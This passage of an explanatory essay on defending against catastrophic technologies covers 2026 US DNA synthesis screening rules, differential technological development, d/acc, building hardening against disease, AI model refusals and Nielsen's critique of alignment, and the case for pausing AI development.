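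These methods protect secrets well, but they cover very little of what the Panopticon was meant to cover. DNA screening misses harmful sequences that aren't on the list and orders to companies that don't take part. Warhead inspection can confirm the weapons a government presents, but can't find hidden ones. Even with encryption, someone must decide what goes on the list. A government could add harmless sequences to obstruct a rival's research, and customers couldn't see that it had. Requiring several independent groups to approve each entry would make this harder.

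Nielsen says that current understanding doesn't allow surveillance that protects everyone's interests by design. Existing techniques look for known dangers at a few checkpoints, and a new recipe that used only common materials would never reach one.

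## Making a plan harder to carry out or survive its use

Societies can defend themselves without watching everyone. Governments can guard dangerous ingredients, researchers can try to invent the protection before the danger, builders can make towns harder to damage, and AI companies can make their models refuse to help. Bostrom turned to surveillance because none of these works against every possible black ball. But nobody knows which black balls exist, and a partial defence may be enough against the ones people find.

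### Rare ingredients and common ones

Controlling an ingredient works best when few people hold it and nobody else can easily make it, as with fissile material. The number of holders matters because any of them might lose or sell some. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing or selling enough for an attack. This would happen about once every ten years with 100 holders, and about 10,000 times a year with ten million.

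Bostrom says that controlling an ingredient fails when too many parts of the economy need it, or when it is already everywhere by the time someone discovers the danger. Both are true of the metal, glass and batteries in his imaginary bomb. Living things are also hard to control because someone who steals a microbe can grow more of it, which they couldn't do with uranium.

Synthetic DNA is an intermediate case. Every living cell contains DNA, but making a long stretch with a chosen sequence takes special equipment, so laboratories have usually bought it from specialist companies. Governments can therefore control a service instead of a substance. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone, rather than letting people buy their own synthesis machines. But 王 (2026) notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, that benchtop machines now let researchers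 make the sequences they want in their own laboratories.

### DNA screening in late 2026

For years, companies screened DNA orders only if they chose to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. Gammack, who works in the industry, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may take business from one that doesn't.

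On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening compulsory for part of the market. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who their customers are and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

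The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It replaces a 2024 framework that President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace within 90 days, though they took 18 months. The main improvement is that NIST will test suppliers and their software, whereas the government previously relied largely on suppliers' own assurances.

The policy's biggest gap is that it binds only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no such funding. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, says the policy also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own. A later administration could weaken the policy, and NIST may not get the money to do its part.

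Only a law could cover private buyers. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

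Support for such a law is unusually broad. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June. In the letter, which appears in GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, they ask legislators to require screening for DNA orders and for the equipment that makes DNA.

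An American law would still not cover suppliers that don't sell to Americans. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers. The European Union has proposed new biosecurity safeguards in its Biotech Act, but full negotiations on it had not begun by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, are more hopeful that American rules will spread, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them.

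One aim of the non-profit Sentinel Bio, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), is that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell which companies might let an order through. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 per cent of the companies that screen passed those tests, about 72 per cent of all companies (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. An attacker needs only one success, but wouldn't know which companies made up the other 28 per cent, and choosing wrongly could alert the police.

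Screening also needs constant updating. In October 2025, researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software in computer tests. The screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Even so, Monrad and colleagues think that many current methods may be inadequate without improvements, and that screening could be less robust than they had hoped. They also plan to watch other parts of the supply chain, such as automated laboratories.

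Screening is most useful against someone who wants to misuse something biologists already know is dangerous, because a new recipe wouldn't be on any screening list.

### Inventing the protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It doesn't require anyone to stop an invention permanently. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it matters whether they invent a vaccine before the engineered disease it protects against.

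Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 15 years and the defence against it in 25, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year in between. The total risk over those ten years is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If researchers could delay the technology by four years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap would shrink to two years and the risk to about 4 per cent.

People can only choose which research to slow down or speed up if they have some idea of what it will lead to. In Bostrom's original picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, they have none, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining instead that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour, and that elastic bands connect some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. Where the clue is strong, he firmly advises scientists not to work on biological weapons,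 or on forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the climate. He also advises them to think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines, and to speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks and hidden weapons programmes.

There are usually only weak clues about whether basic research will lead to protective or dangerous technology. In 1925 nobody could have said which quantum mechanics would do. David Collingridge, whose 1980 book on the control of technology Bostrom cites, argued that this problem is general. Nobody knows what a technology will do while it is new enough to steer, and by the time they know, too many people depend on it.

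Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach in 2023 that he calls d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also wants these technologies to work without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. Bostrom's principle has no such condition, so a worldwide surveillance system could count as a protective technology under Bostrom's principle but not under d/acc.

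Neither approach can help much if there is no good defence to find. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't by itself solve a long-lasting vulnerability, whether it lasts because protection is much harder to develop or because destruction keeps its advantage even when technology is fully mature. If the risk stayed at 2 per cent a year, civilisation would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). Delaying the danger by ten years would postpone the start of that century but leave the odds the same. Bostrom still thinks delay is worthwhile, partly because civilisation may be getting better at handling such dangers. He adds that many people would prefer an unavoidable disaster to come after they and their families are dead.

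### Safety that nobody sells

Somebody also has to pay for the protective technologies. Nielsen points out that companies voluntarily supply a great deal of safety, because customers avoid toasters that electrocute them and airlines whose planes crash. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could do anything. The answer was to turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate but would be very slightly safer. Nielsen thinks this shows how much safety the market already demands in aviation.

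Markets do much worse when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Protection against a recipe for ruin is an extreme case of the second problem. A safeguard might cost a company $10 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. If the company has 8 million customers, the safeguard is worth only $1 million to them in total. They won't pay enough to cover its cost, although the world would gain a hundred times what the company spent.

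So governments or charities have to pay for such safeguards, or governments have to require every company to provide them. This is why DNA suppliers are asking for regulation. Nielsen also suggests exploring taxes on AI dangers, because they would make companies bear some of the risk they impose on others.

### What people did about fire

Anybody can start a fire, but people have gone to great lengths to protect themselves. Governments can't keep matches away from arsonists, so societies rely on fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. Nielsen cites an estimate that fire cost the United States more than $300 billion in 2014, or about 1.9 per cent of GDP, with roughly five dollars spent on protection for every dollar of losses.

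Nielsen says that people don't deal with fire by putting guardrails on matches. The comparison works for deliberate harm, which is what a recipe for ruin is mostly about, because an adult arsonist can use a match or lighter despite its safety features. It is less accurate for accidents, which those features do prevent. Safety matches light only on a prepared surface, and the United States has required most cigarette lighters to be child-resistant since 1994.

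Unlike policing, hardening the world can succeed without stopping every attempt. If each patient with a new disease would infect three others, measures that together prevent just over two-thirds of infections will end the epidemic. Each measure can be far from perfect, and nobody has to identify the attacker.

However, people learned to protect themselves from fire over thousands of years, and those fires left survivors. People may not get the same chance to learn from a recipe for ruin, and builders can't test a house against a danger that nobody has described. Hardening is also expensive. If ten dangers each needed as much money as fire, the United States would spend about a sixth of its GDP on protection.

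### Buildings that keep germs out

Nielsen credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that space in a BSL-3 laboratory, which is designed for work with germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, costs within a small multiple of what property costs in San Francisco. Both are very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Nielsen calls the observation perhaps slightly tongue-in-cheek, but he thinks society might have both the motive and the money to secure every building if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

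At that price, sheltering everyone would take a very long time. If the United States spent another $273 billion a year, as much as it spent on fire protection, it could build 273 million square feet a year, or less than one square foot per person. The same money could give five million essential workers about 55 square feet each, the size of a small room, which might let them keep the power and water running during a pandemic. The design would also have to change, because a BSL-3 laboratory keeps its air pressure low to stop germs getting out, while a shelter would keep it high to stop them getting in.

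Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light that kills germs can give ordinary buildings some of the protection for far less money. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets out how much clean air the people in a room need when the risk of infection is high. Owners don't have to follow it unless a local code requires it. Many won't, because a shop owner pays the full cost of cleaning the air, while much of the benefit goes to people the customers meet later.

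More speculatively, Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that detect threats in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. If they worked, people could respond to a new disease without waiting for institutions. But software that could alter millions of immune systems would itself be a very attractive target.

Clean indoor air would protect people well against a virus that spreads mainly through indoor air, but it would do little against a crop disease or a mirror bacterium living in soil. According to 王, Gronvall argues that governments should also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparations. These would help in natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones, so they would be worth having even if no recipe for ruin exists.

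### What AI refuses to tell

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This can stop an attacker who relies on one of those models, as Nielsen's teenager might. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and refuse what society considers unsafe. Nielsen thinks it can't remove the danger, because the danger comes from understanding how the world works, and any system that understands the world well enough will have dangerous knowledge.

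Other developers will also build models with fewer restrictions. Nielsen doubts that national militaries would accept a model that hides truths from them, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards from downloadable models. He adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while the limits on what an AI may reveal depend on a social agreement that keeps changing. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to remain much easier to build than aligned ones.

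He also argues that much alignment work has increased the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped to start a race towards superintelligence. In a postscript of June 2025, he wrote that he believed many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he had never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

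In the postscript, Nielsen also answers critics who thought he opposed aligning AI at all. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary to reach the Olympics but not enough by itself. He accepts that a sceptic could argue from history that people in 5000 BCE would have expected widespread destruction if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but their descendants developed the rule of law and democracy. Nielsen agrees that better government helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough this time. He says he wishes he knew what people should do instead of alignment.

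The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different objection. He argued that if a single AI system became too powerful for anyone to challenge, everything would depend on that system's aims, and alignment would be the main goal after all. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that companies will always pay plenty of people to work on it.

That reply weakens his charge against the researchers. If companies can always find people for this work, one person's decision to accept or refuse a job there will hardly affect the speed of the race. His position on open models is also awkward. He tentatively favours making the most advanced models publicly available because outsiders could test them more thoroughly, but safeguards are easiest to remove from models that are public.

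Even short-lived safeguards can be valuable. Bostrom points out that at first only experts in certain laboratories may be able to use a new destructive technology. Screening the people who work there could reduce the risk for several years while others prepare a defence. Refusals by AI models could buy time in the same way. Suppose that unrestricted models lag a year behind the best models with safeguards. The delay would achieve little unless defenders used that year to strengthen their defences, for example by using the better models to design vaccines and find weaknesses in DNA screening.

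Nielsen expects attackers to have the advantage because a defence often has to reach the whole of society. That is probably true of vaccines and buildings, but less true of software, where companies can sometimes fix a flaw before the public hears of it, as they did with one in DNA screening software.

Refusals can also work with other barriers. If they stopped 90 per cent of attackers and DNA screening stopped 72 per cent of the rest, only 2.8 per cent would get past both. Ten separate attempts would still have about a 25 per cent chance of at least one success. The real chance would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely than average to get past the other.

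### Slowing AI down

A pause or slowdown in AI development is another kind of safety that markets won't supply, and Nielsen includes it among the things worth working on. He worries that AI could find destructive technologies faster than society can respond. In 2025, Buterin suggested more specifically that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time, to give people time to get ready.

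A pause would also delay the defences that AI might invent. Suppose AI would find a recipe for ruin in ten years and a defence in twelve. A five-year pause would move these to 15 and 17 years, and the world would still be exposed for two years. But suppose the defence is a treaty or a new building code, which would take 12 years with or without AI. The pause would then delay only the recipe, and the defence would be ready three years before it. A pause is therefore most useful when the missing defences depend on slow political or construction work, and when people do that work during the pause. If one government secretly ignored the pause, it might find the recipe first, while everyone else had stopped using AI to look for a defence.
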